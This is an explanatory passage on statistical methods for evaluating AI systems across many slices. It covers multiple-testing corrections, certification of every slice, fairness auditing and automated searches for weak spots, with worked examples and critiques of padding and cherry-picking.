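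The most useful check on individual slices is to collect more cases for those whose direct and modelled estimates disagree most. Adding 200 questions about housing benefit would raise the weight on that slice's own data from 25% to nearly 80% if the failure rate stayed at 40%, and the choice of model would then matter much less.

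## What goes wrong when many slices are tested at once, and how is it corrected?

The council will also want to know which of its 30 kinds of question the chatbot handles worse than the others. If a slice is no worse, a test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 30 tests, at least one false alarm is likely.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 slices, none of which differs from its comparator, and the tests are independent. Each test avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95, so all 20 avoid one with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

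1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

Tests of slices are often related because the slices share cases or a comparator. This usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but not the expected number of false alarms. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. Six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In the simulation, the chance was 19%, still almost four times the intended 5%.

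To correct for this, an evaluator first has to define the family of comparisons, which is the set of tests whose false findings are counted together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If an evaluator reports 20 weak slices and one of them is wrong, that is a family-wise error, but only 5% of the findings are false.

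### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose the health service tests whether its medication assistant fails more often in each of ten languages than in English. The sorted p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Without a correction, the five languages with p-values below 0.05 count as findings.

With the **Bonferroni correction**, the service divides 5% by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only the language with a p-value of 0.001 is below that threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 10 × 0.005 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

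Under **Holm's method**, the service compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If that passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.001 passes, but 0.008 is above 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056, so there is again one finding. A second p-value of 0.0053 would have passed under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's.

Holm's method has the same family-wise guarantee as Bonferroni's. Suppose m₀ of the languages are really no worse than English. When the service first wrongly finds one of them worse, all m₀ are still being tested, so the p-value limit is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of their p-values is that small is at most 5%, and so is the chance of any false finding. Holm's method never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except simplicity.

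The **Benjamini-Hochberg** method controls the false discovery rate. The service compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/10, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports the language with that p-value and all the languages with smaller ones.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
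| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

The last p-value within its limit is 0.019, so there are four findings. A language can count as a finding even if its p-value is above its own limit, as long as a later p-value in the list is within its limit. For example, there would still be four findings if the second p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.008.

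The guarantee holds on average over many evaluations, and it requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways. It also applies to the list of findings as a whole. The service can expect few false findings if it publishes all four, but the 5% no longer applies if a journalist picks one of them because it makes the best story.

An evaluator who chooses the correction after seeing these p-values can decide whether to report one, four or five weak languages. The analysis plan should therefore specify both the correction and the family of tests it covers.

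### Overlapping slices

Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when slices overlap heavily. If an evaluator tests women, people over 65 and women over 65, a run of bad luck among the older women affects all three results. The permutation max-T method takes this overlap into account. It has five steps:

1. Calculate a test statistic T for each slice, usually the gap in failure rates divided by its standard error.
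2. Shuffle the results (pass or fail) at random among the cases, but leave each case in its slices.
3. Calculate T again for every slice and write down only the largest value.
4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times.
5. Report a slice if its original T is larger than 95% of the values written down.

Shuffling breaks any link between the slices and the failures, so the list shows how large the biggest gap tends to be by chance alone. The adjusted p-value for a slice is

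(1 + number of shuffles whose largest T is at least the slice's own T)/(1 + number of shuffles).

For ten slices, Bonferroni's method requires a gap of 2.81 standard errors, however correlated the slices are. The max-T cut-off is 1.96 if the slices are identical, the same as for a single two-sided test. It rises to about 2.7 if every pair of slices has a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.80 if the slices are independent. Max-T therefore helps mainly when the slices are nearly copies of one another, as when an evaluator tries several length thresholds for "long conversation".

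The shuffling has to match the structure of the data. If 200 calls come from ten taxi drivers, the evaluator should not shuffle them as though they came from 200 people. If the test uses the same questions in every language, the evaluator should shuffle results only between versions of the same question.

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, *meval*, uses a simpler combination, running a separate permutation test for each slice and then applying Holm's method. Users can reduce the number of tests by setting a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine.

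### How a correction can flatter the system

Suppose the health service adds 90 irrelevant slices to its ten languages, such as the day of the week or the first letter of the user's street, and all 90 have p-values above 0.05. With 100 tests in the family, Bonferroni's limit falls to 0.0005, so the language with a p-value of 0.001 no longer counts as a finding. Holm's method stops at the first step. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the first five limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.002 and 0.0025, and every p-value is above its limit. All the findings disappear, although the assistant and the evidence about the ten languages have not changed.

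Much less padding can also hide findings. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, adding three irrelevant slices reduces the four findings to one, and adding 41 leaves none under any of the three methods. A company could do this without falsifying anything, and a reader might mistake the long list of slices for thoroughness. The correction for 134 attributes in Meding and Hagendorff's medical survey could hide two of the three racial gaps in this way.

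A critic of the system can also pad the family, for example by adding ten slices in which everyone already knows that the assistant fails, with p-values near zero. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the language with a p-value of 0.030 then ranks 15th of 20, its limit rises to 15 × 0.05/20 = 0.0375, and it becomes a finding.

### Which slices belong in the family?

The best protection is a short primary family, chosen from the risk map before anyone sees the results. If the plan had included only the five languages with small p-values, Holm's method would have confirmed all five. But the service can't choose those five afterwards, because it would be selecting them by their results.

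Drug regulators have a similar problem because most clinical trials measure several outcomes, or endpoints. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, its guidance for the pharmaceutical industry, the FDA ranks endpoints by clinical importance, from those required for approval down to exploratory ones. The FDA considers a correction unnecessary for exploratory endpoints because they generally don't support definitive conclusions. AI evaluators can do the same by correcting for multiple comparisons among the primary slices and labelling all others as exploratory.

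Ordered testing, which the guidance calls the fixed-sequence method, avoids dividing the 5%. The service ranks the languages by importance in advance. It tests the most important one at the full 5% level and continues to the next only if it finds a difference. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, because the first time the service tests a language that is no worse than English, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and without a false alarm the testing stops.

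When slices are tested in order of importance, one non-significant result prevents any later result from being confirmed. If the p-values in that order begin 0.012, 0.030, 0.008, 0.35 and 0.001, the service confirms the results for the first three languages and stops at the fourth, so it never reaches the fifth, which has the strongest evidence. The service should still investigate the fifth language, but it can't present that result as confirmed by the plan.

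The service can also define families by risk, so it might treat all comparisons of unsafe doses as one family and all comparisons of needless referrals as another. Adding 90 slices about referrals then can't hide a problem with doses. But the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the report can rise to about 10%, because each family has its own 5% chance of one. This seems acceptable if different people act on the two sets of results, but not if the service splits its slices into ten families just to avoid the correction.

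### Proving that every slice is safe

The tests so far treat a slice as no worse than its comparator until the data show otherwise. But a company that claims its system is safe everywhere should have to prove it. The test then treats each slice's failure rate as above the limit, and the slice passes only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is below the limit.

To claim that every slice meets its limit, the company must show that each one passes at the ordinary 5% level, but it doesn't need to correct for the number of slices. Suppose the system breaches the limit in one of ten slices. The company would make the false claim only if that slice passed by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other slices it tests. If several slices breach the limit, all of them would have to pass. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle.

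A safe system can easily fail when it has to pass every slice, unless each slice has many cases. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is only 0.1% in every slice. With 299 cases per slice, the minimum for a pass, the system must have no failures. It passes a single slice 74% of the time, all of five slices 22% of the time and all of ten only 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases per slice, it can have up to four failures in each and still pass, and it passes all ten about 96% of the time.

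This rule also removes the incentive to pad the list, because ninety irrelevant slices would make the company's claim harder to prove. The company would instead want to test as few slices as possible, so someone has to check the list against the risk map.

The principle doesn't cover separate claims about individual slices. Suppose the company tests ten independent slices, all with a failure rate just over the limit, and advertises those that pass. The chance of at least one false claim is about 40%. To keep it below 5% with Bonferroni's method, the company needs one-sided 99.5% bounds, which raises the minimum number of failure-free cases per slice from 299 to 528.

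### Certifying and flagging many groups

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) control the family-wise error rate when an auditor certifies groups for which a model works well enough. When the auditor flags groups for which the model works badly, they control only the false discovery rate, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate.

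For certification, they calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. Their method resembles max-T but uses the bootstrap instead of shuffling. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and measure how far each group's result moves from the original. For each new sample, they record the largest movement in any group. They use a value near the upper end of these, t*, to set the margin for every group.

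Tiny groups move so much between samples that they would dominate the maximum and make the margins uselessly wide for everyone. Cherian and Candès therefore scale the movements so that, for all but the smallest groups, the margin is roughly

t* × standard deviation/√(group's share of the data).

A group one quarter the size of another gets a margin twice as wide. When a group's share falls below a chosen threshold (1% in the experiments), the margin widens much faster as the group shrinks.

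One example uses a model that gives a range for each prediction. The ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time on average, but might do so less often for some inputs. The researchers checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, which ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The guarantee holds for any of the 1,275 intervals, even one a reader picks after seeing the results.

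They also tested the method on simulated data with known true values. They set a target of 10% for the share of runs with at least one wrong bound, and repeated each test 200 times.

| Test cases | Runs with at least one wrong bound | Groups certified, of those that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 15% |
| 200 | 19% | 27% |
| 400 | 16% | 43% |
| 800 | 12% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 12% | 74% |

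The guarantee is exact only in the limit of very large samples. With 200 cases, the error rate was almost twice the intended one, though Cherian and Candès describe the shortfall in small samples as minimal. Groups that barely meet the limit are also very hard to certify. Even with 1,600 cases, the researchers could certify that prediction ranges contained the true value more than 90% of the time for at most 6% of the intervals that qualified.

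To flag poorly served groups, the auditor calculates a p-value for each group and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This provably controls the false discovery rate, even when groups overlap, if each case has a yes-or-no outcome and the auditor compares the groups with a fixed target. In a test on census data with 89 groups defined by age, race and gender, the false discovery rate was at most 4.5%, against an allowed 10%. It also stayed low when the target was an average estimated from the same data. These figures don't show how many poorly served groups the audit missed.

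They then applied both methods to the COMPAS reoffending scores of 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. (The number of groups is 48 in the paper's text but 58 in a caption.) The audit flagged younger Black defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25, which suggests that the disparity affects young defendants in general.

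The results were different on Northpointe's preferred metric, the share of people with a high score who reoffend. Among defendants with high scores, Black people were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white people, with 90% confidence. The audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 on this metric, so a high score was less reliable for women than for the average defendant.

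### Why a single measure of the gap is too high

Some evaluators avoid separate tests and summarise all the slices in one number, such as the difference between the best and worst slices. Chance affects these summaries too. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that six common measures of the gap between groups are too high on average, because random variation adds to the measured gap.

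For the variance between groups, the excess is easy to calculate:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In one of their simulations, a model has an accuracy of 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. On average, the best and worst groups would be about 28 points apart. If the same 5,000 people were split into five groups of 1,000, the gap would be only about 3 points. An evaluator who splits the data into 100 languages and five age bands might therefore conclude that accuracy varies much more by language than by age, when it doesn't vary by either.

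Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance, as the council did when it estimated how much its kinds of question really differed. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the same correction is too small when evaluators use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval, because each resampled dataset contains the original sample's random variation plus its own. The researchers therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result, which they call the double-corrected estimator.

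They tested 95% bootstrap intervals in four simulated settings, with 1,000 repetitions each.

| Estimator | Coverage when all groups perform equally | Coverage when groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 10% to 15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 60% to 68% |
| Double-corrected | over 99% | 93% to 95% |

They then trained a model to predict high earners in the *Adult* census dataset. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals suggested with high confidence that the model recognised high earners more often in some racial and age groups than in others. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data can't rule out equal performance.

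A correct summary of the variation between groups can still hide a serious failure. If a model has 80% accuracy in 99 groups and 30% in one, the true standard deviation between groups is only 5 points. An evaluator worried about a single dangerous slice still has to check the slices one by one.

### Should evaluators correct at all?

Evaluators who want strict corrections argue that anyone who tests enough slices will find a weakness somewhere, so an uncorrected finding from a long list is poor evidence. Mandujano Reyes tested six language models on 1,497 questions and compared all 15 pairs of models. Five differences were significant without a correction, but only three remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. A company that had advertised one of the other two differences would have had weak support for its claim.

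Rothman (1990) is the best-known opponent of correction, and *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) counts his paper, *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, as the clearest statement of the objection. Each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false alarm however many tests a researcher runs, so more tests produce more false alarms simply because there are more of them. Rothman argued that correcting reduces false alarms but causes researchers to miss real effects. He also objected that correcting means assuming chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws.

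Other critics find it strange that the evidence about one slice should depend on how many other slices the evaluator tested. If the evaluator also tests a slice for each day of the week, the model still gives Somali speakers just as many wrong answers. This is a strong argument against correcting across a large, arbitrary family of slices, but a weaker one against correcting across closely related slices from which the evaluator will pick the worst.

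Frane answers a different complaint by arguing that Bonferroni's method gives a separate result for each hypothesis. One critic had compared the corrections to telling a doctor that some of a patient's 20 laboratory tests are abnormal, without saying which. Frane says this comparison fits a single test of the whole family of hypotheses. Bonferroni's method also controls the error rate when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so it does not assume that everything is due to chance.

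Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, doubt that two groups ever differ by exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. Corrections for multiple comparisons widen the confidence intervals but don't change the estimates. Gelman and colleagues would instead fit one model to all the groups, which pulls the estimates toward each other and so makes chance findings rarer.

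They tested this in a simulation based on coaching programmes in eight schools, where the differences between the true effects were much smaller than the random errors in measuring them. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 runs.

| | Separate tests, no correction | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
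| Significant comparisons with the right direction | 63% | 89% |

When the true effects varied twice as much, the joint model found six times as many significant differences, and 96% of them had the right direction. In a comparison of school test scores across US states, where the real differences were large, the model found more clear differences than a false discovery correction did. An ordinary correction can't adapt this way because its limits depend on the number of tests and the p-values, but not on how much the groups really vary.

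The joint model works only if its assumptions about the groups are reasonable. In the simulation, the researchers drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the model assumed. A single dangerous slice would not fit this pattern, and the model could shrink its estimate toward the average, as the council's model could with housing benefit. Gelman and colleagues accept that complex sets of comparisons, such as two sexes, three treatments, four racial groups and five outcomes, need more than a simple model that treats the 120 combinations as similar groups.

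They also accept that a correction can make sense when real differences are tiny. Their example is a study that reported, with a p-value of 0.015, that very attractive parents have more daughters. They counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made with the same data, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025. Known differences in the sex ratio are usually under 1 percentage point, so chance was a far better explanation for the result than the parents' attractiveness.

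AI evaluators can partly answer this objection by testing against a tolerance instead of zero, as Cherian and Candès do when they flag only gaps of more than 5 points. Few people would believe that a chatbot fails equally often in Welsh and in English, but its failure rate may well be no more than 5 points higher in Welsh.

### What a false alarm costs

How strict the correction should be also depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed problems. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 slices, of which two have a true failure rate of 20% and the rest have the same 10% rate as the comparator. With about 200 cases in each slice, an uncorrected test has 80% power to detect each of the two worse slices. Bonferroni's method reduces that power to about 41%.

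| | False alarms expected | Weak slices missed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Bonferroni | 0.05 | 1.18 |

The correction prevents about 0.86 false alarms and causes 0.78 additional misses, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm does nearly as much harm as a miss. If a false alarm means that a pharmacist checks another 200 answers, and a miss means that children get wrong doses, the service should not correct at this stage. It can test the flagged slices again on fresh cases before announcing any results. To keep 80% power with the correction, it would need about 1.9 times as many cases from the start.

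But false alarms can also cause harm. Lum and colleagues warn that developers who try to remove a gap that doesn't exist may make the model worse for everyone. A team that receives many false alarms may also start to ignore them. Benjamini-Hochberg lets the evaluator compromise by choosing what share of false findings to accept. If the health service accepts 20% instead of 5%, it flags all five languages with small p-values.

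The dispute becomes easier to settle when the evaluator says what the result is for:

| What the evaluator wants to say | Mistake to avoid | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The system does worse in this slice, and someone should be held responsible | A false accusation | Holm or max-T on a short planned family |
| These slices need a closer look | A missed danger | Benjamini-Hochberg with a generous rate, or no correction, then fresh cases |
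| Every slice meets its limit | False reassurance | Each slice must pass at 5%, without a correction |
| These particular slices meet their limits | False reassurance | Bounds that hold for all slices at once |
| This is our best estimate for each of many similar slices | Treating chance as a real difference | A joint model, published next to the direct estimates |

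## How can unforeseen weak spots be searched for without reporting noise?

A correction for multiple tests works only on slices someone thought to test. To find other weak spots, evaluators must search the results for clusters of failures. A search can cover thousands of candidate slices, so it will produce many more false alarms than a short planned list.

### Failures that a fixed list misses

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which every group on the list looks fine. In a population that is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race, a classifier gives a positive decision to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else.

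| Positive decisions | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, an evaluator who checks race and gender separately will find perfect equality, whereas in *Gender Shades* the separate error rates for women and for people with darker skin gave some sign of the problem. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less clear-cut violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

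One of their datasets has 18 protected attributes, which would give 262,144 combinations even if each attribute had only two values. They prove that auditing so many groups is as hard as a known learning problem, which is roughly to find a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the attributes. Probably no fast method can solve that problem in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice.

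A search also needs a limit on what counts as a group. Any imperfect classifier fails 100% of the time on the group of people it misclassified, so finding that group is uninformative. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a simple rule about people's attributes.

Risk maps can also miss weak spots. In the health service example, 12 of 30 serious errors might fall outside the planned slices. Sometimes the first sign of a weak spot is a single mistake. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, asked which city is further north, answered Montreal instead of London. This may be an isolated error, or the model may generally treat colder cities as further north.

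### Searching for failures and searching for good news

A company selects slices by their results whether it searches for its system's best slice or its worst. A falsely reported weakness wastes the time of whoever checks it, but a falsely reported strength may lead people to rely on the system where it is no better than elsewhere, and nobody has much reason to check. A real weakness also disproves the claim that a system works for everyone, whereas a real strength in one slice doesn't show how well the system works in the others.

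Evaluators should search for failures much more freely than for successes. But chance exaggerates the worst result as much as the best one, and critics can pick unlucky slices as easily as companies can pick lucky ones. Any slice found this way is exploratory, meaning that the results suggested it, and it has to be tested on fresh data before it can support a conclusion.

### Searching combinations of attributes

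If every test case has labels such as age, language or lighting, a program can go through the combinations. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder that starts with single attributes. It compares each slice with all the remaining cases, and reports the slice if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough. The measure of size is

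effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere)/√(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere),

where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. An effect size of 1 means that the two sets of losses differ by about one standard deviation. If a slice doesn't qualify, the program adds a second attribute and tries again, then a third. In a test on census data, a model that predicted income had an average loss of 0.35 overall and 0.56 for people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

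Slice Finder limits false alarms with a method called alpha-investing. The method starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds some back whenever a test finds a significant difference. This suits a search because, unlike Bonferroni's method, it doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance.

Once Slice Finder has reported a slice, it doesn't divide it further. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this can hide the worst slices, which may lie inside larger ones. Their program gives every slice a score instead:

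score = w × (slice's error rate/overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) × (all cases/cases in the slice − 1).

The user chooses w, the weight given to errors relative to slice size. In the helpline company's first test, calls with street noise had twice the overall failure rate and made up 160 of the 1,000 calls. With w = 0.95, this slice's score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5.25 = 0.69. With w = 0.5, the score is −2.1, and SliceLine drops any slice whose score isn't above zero. Whatever the value of w, it would skip the 20 speakerphone calls, because its default minimum for a dataset of this size is 32 cases.

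SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination. A combined slice can't contain more cases or more errors than either of its parts, so the program can often rule out a whole branch of combinations at once. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the same search for computer vision. The search might start with men, then narrow to men who are at least 90% hidden from view.

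Sagadeeva and Boehm seem too optimistic in considering false discoveries unlikely on the grounds that SliceLine returns only a few large slices and people inspect them. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, combined up to three at a time, define 9,920 slices. If a system were equally good in all of them, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would still flag about 500, and a program that returns the top few would return those where the system looked worst by chance. A minimum slice size makes the chance differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

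### Searching without labels

Photographs and conversations often have no labels for the property that matters. Stanford AI Lab's tool Domino searches for weak spots in image models without such labels. It uses an existing model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters with many errors and describes each cluster with the phrase whose numbers are closest to it. When the researchers used Domino on a widely available image classifier, the clusters suggested that the classifier had trouble with racing cars and photographs taken inside a car.

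Domino was tested on 1,235 models trained to do badly on slices chosen in advance. It found 36% of these slices, more than the other methods tested. If such a tool finds no hidden slices, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

Bi and colleagues point out that a clustering algorithm divides the data even when all the cases come from one uniform population. If evaluators then test for differences between the clusters on the same data, they can find large ones that the algorithm created.

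### Letting a language model propose the differences

A language model can read many answers and suggest what is wrong with them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use one to compare a model before and after its developers change it. Their method groups similar prompts and has both versions answer them. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference between the versions. A second language model uses this description to judge which version wrote each answer to other prompts from the same group. The proposal passes if these judgements are better than chance after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

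The researchers first planted differences by instructing one version to adopt one of 36 personalities. They tried each personality four times, and the method recovered the planted one in every run. They then tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that asked the model to complete a passage, about 10 of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers.

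Researchers had edited ten facts in a third model, including one involving Albania's capital. The edited model often drifted into Albanian or Soviet politics when writing about something else. A conventional yes-or-no test of the same model had shown almost no change.

This kind of search is cheap, at about nine cents per proposal. But passing shows only that a description is good enough to tell the two versions apart, and parts of it may be wrong. The method also relies on typical answers, so it can miss a failure that happens once in a thousand. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use *BEHAVIORBOX* to search for much finer differences, such as which of two models better predicts "were" after "if you". They present the tool as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods.

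### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Someone still has to decide what a cluster of failures has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 computer science students sets of up to 20 photographs and asked them to describe the group of images on which an object-recognition model did badly. The sets came from Domino or a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's mistakes.

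The students wrote 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description and found enough for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
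| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four was wrong.

Students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the photographs in a set clearly shared a theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two tools. Because the tools are built to pick out mistakes, they may return 15 photographs of trains in snow that the model got wrong and leave out 200 that it got right. Three students saw each set, and for 75% of the tools' sets, at least one described a different group from the others.

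The participants were students looking at everyday objects. A radiologist examining X-rays might do better, but a convincing description is still not enough to establish a weak spot. If a carmaker wrongly concludes that its system misses stop signs in snow, it may spend a winter collecting the wrong data, and retraining on it could make the system worse elsewhere.

### Decoys and a holdout set

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report. Evaluators first list yes-or-no properties of the test cases, such as "the question is long", without looking at the errors they will analyse. They then randomly split the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set, which they keep aside to check what they find.

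In the discovery set, they calculate the gap in error rates between cases with and without each property. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, they make decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels of a property among the cases. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original but no real connection with the errors. For any threshold, the estimated share of false selections is

(number of properties × share of decoys that reach the threshold)/number of properties that reach it.

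Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys reach a threshold. Since 5% of the decoys reach it, 10 × 5% = 0.5 properties would be expected to do so by chance, and the estimated false share is 0.5/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%.

The evaluators then recalculate the gap for each selected property in the holdout set. They confirm the pattern if the same group still has the higher error rate, the gap is at least 10 points and both groups are large enough.

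For the first test, the researchers wrote 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to find a code in a set of linked tables. They designed some questions to require a longer chain of lookups. The model got 58 questions wrong. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap in discovery set, in points | Gap in holdout set, in points |
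|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

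The first five rows all describe one weakness, the long chain, and the last describes questions the model did better on. The "six confirmed patterns" therefore show only one real problem, which the researchers had built in. Several of the model's wrong answers were codes from partway along the chain.

They then used two public benchmarks: 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. JANUS confirmed no weak spots on either. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2, compared with overall rates of 44% and 51%. JANUS didn't test those exact combinations, so its results neither confirm them nor rule them out.

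The decoys had no advantage over standard methods. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties and nothing on the benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms when the researchers shuffled the errors among the cases 50,000 times, so that any pattern had to be false. With the LongBench v2 set-up, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg. In the other two set-ups, the rates were 3.3% and 2.6% for JANUS and 1.4% and 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

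The main reason is that LongBench v2 had 41 properties but only 100 decoys. If the properties are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the 41 shows a gap so large that chance produces it only 1% of the time. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 decoys shows a gap that large, in which case JANUS estimates the share of false selections as zero. In a separate run with 1,000 decoys, false confirmations fell from 8.4% to 3.7%. For simple yes-or-no properties, evaluators may as well use Benjamini-Hochberg with a holdout set.

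### What "nothing confirmed" means

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property, present in half the cases, actually raised the error rate from a base of 40%.

| Set-up | Gap of 5 points confirmed | Gap of 10 points confirmed | Gap of 15 points confirmed | Gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions (160) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
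| MuSiQue (150) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

With the LongBench v2 set-up, JANUS would miss a real gap of 15 points in about 96% of audits. The researchers should have expected an empty list whether or not such a gap existed, so the empty list is almost no evidence about gaps of this size. A company that searched 115 cases and announced that it had found no weak spots would be making the same mistake as one that treats "no significant difference" as a pass.

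The holdout check alone needs far more data, and the discovery stage needs cases as well. By the paper's approximation, a property with a true gap of 15 points has an 80% chance of passing with about 280 holdout cases if half of them have the property, or about 780 if a tenth do. A true gap of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time even in a large holdout set, because the rule requires an observed gap of at least 10. Evaluators who care about smaller gaps have to lower that minimum before they start.

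### Why a discovered gap shrinks

A search that reports only slices with large observed gaps tends to overstate those gaps, even when the weakness is real, because a gap is more likely to look large when chance has added to it. Suppose a slice truly fails 5 points more often than the rest, and the standard error of the gap is also 5 points. A tool that reports only gaps of more than 1.96 standard errors will report this slice in about 17% of samples. In those samples, the average reported gap is 12.5 points, two and a half times the true gap.

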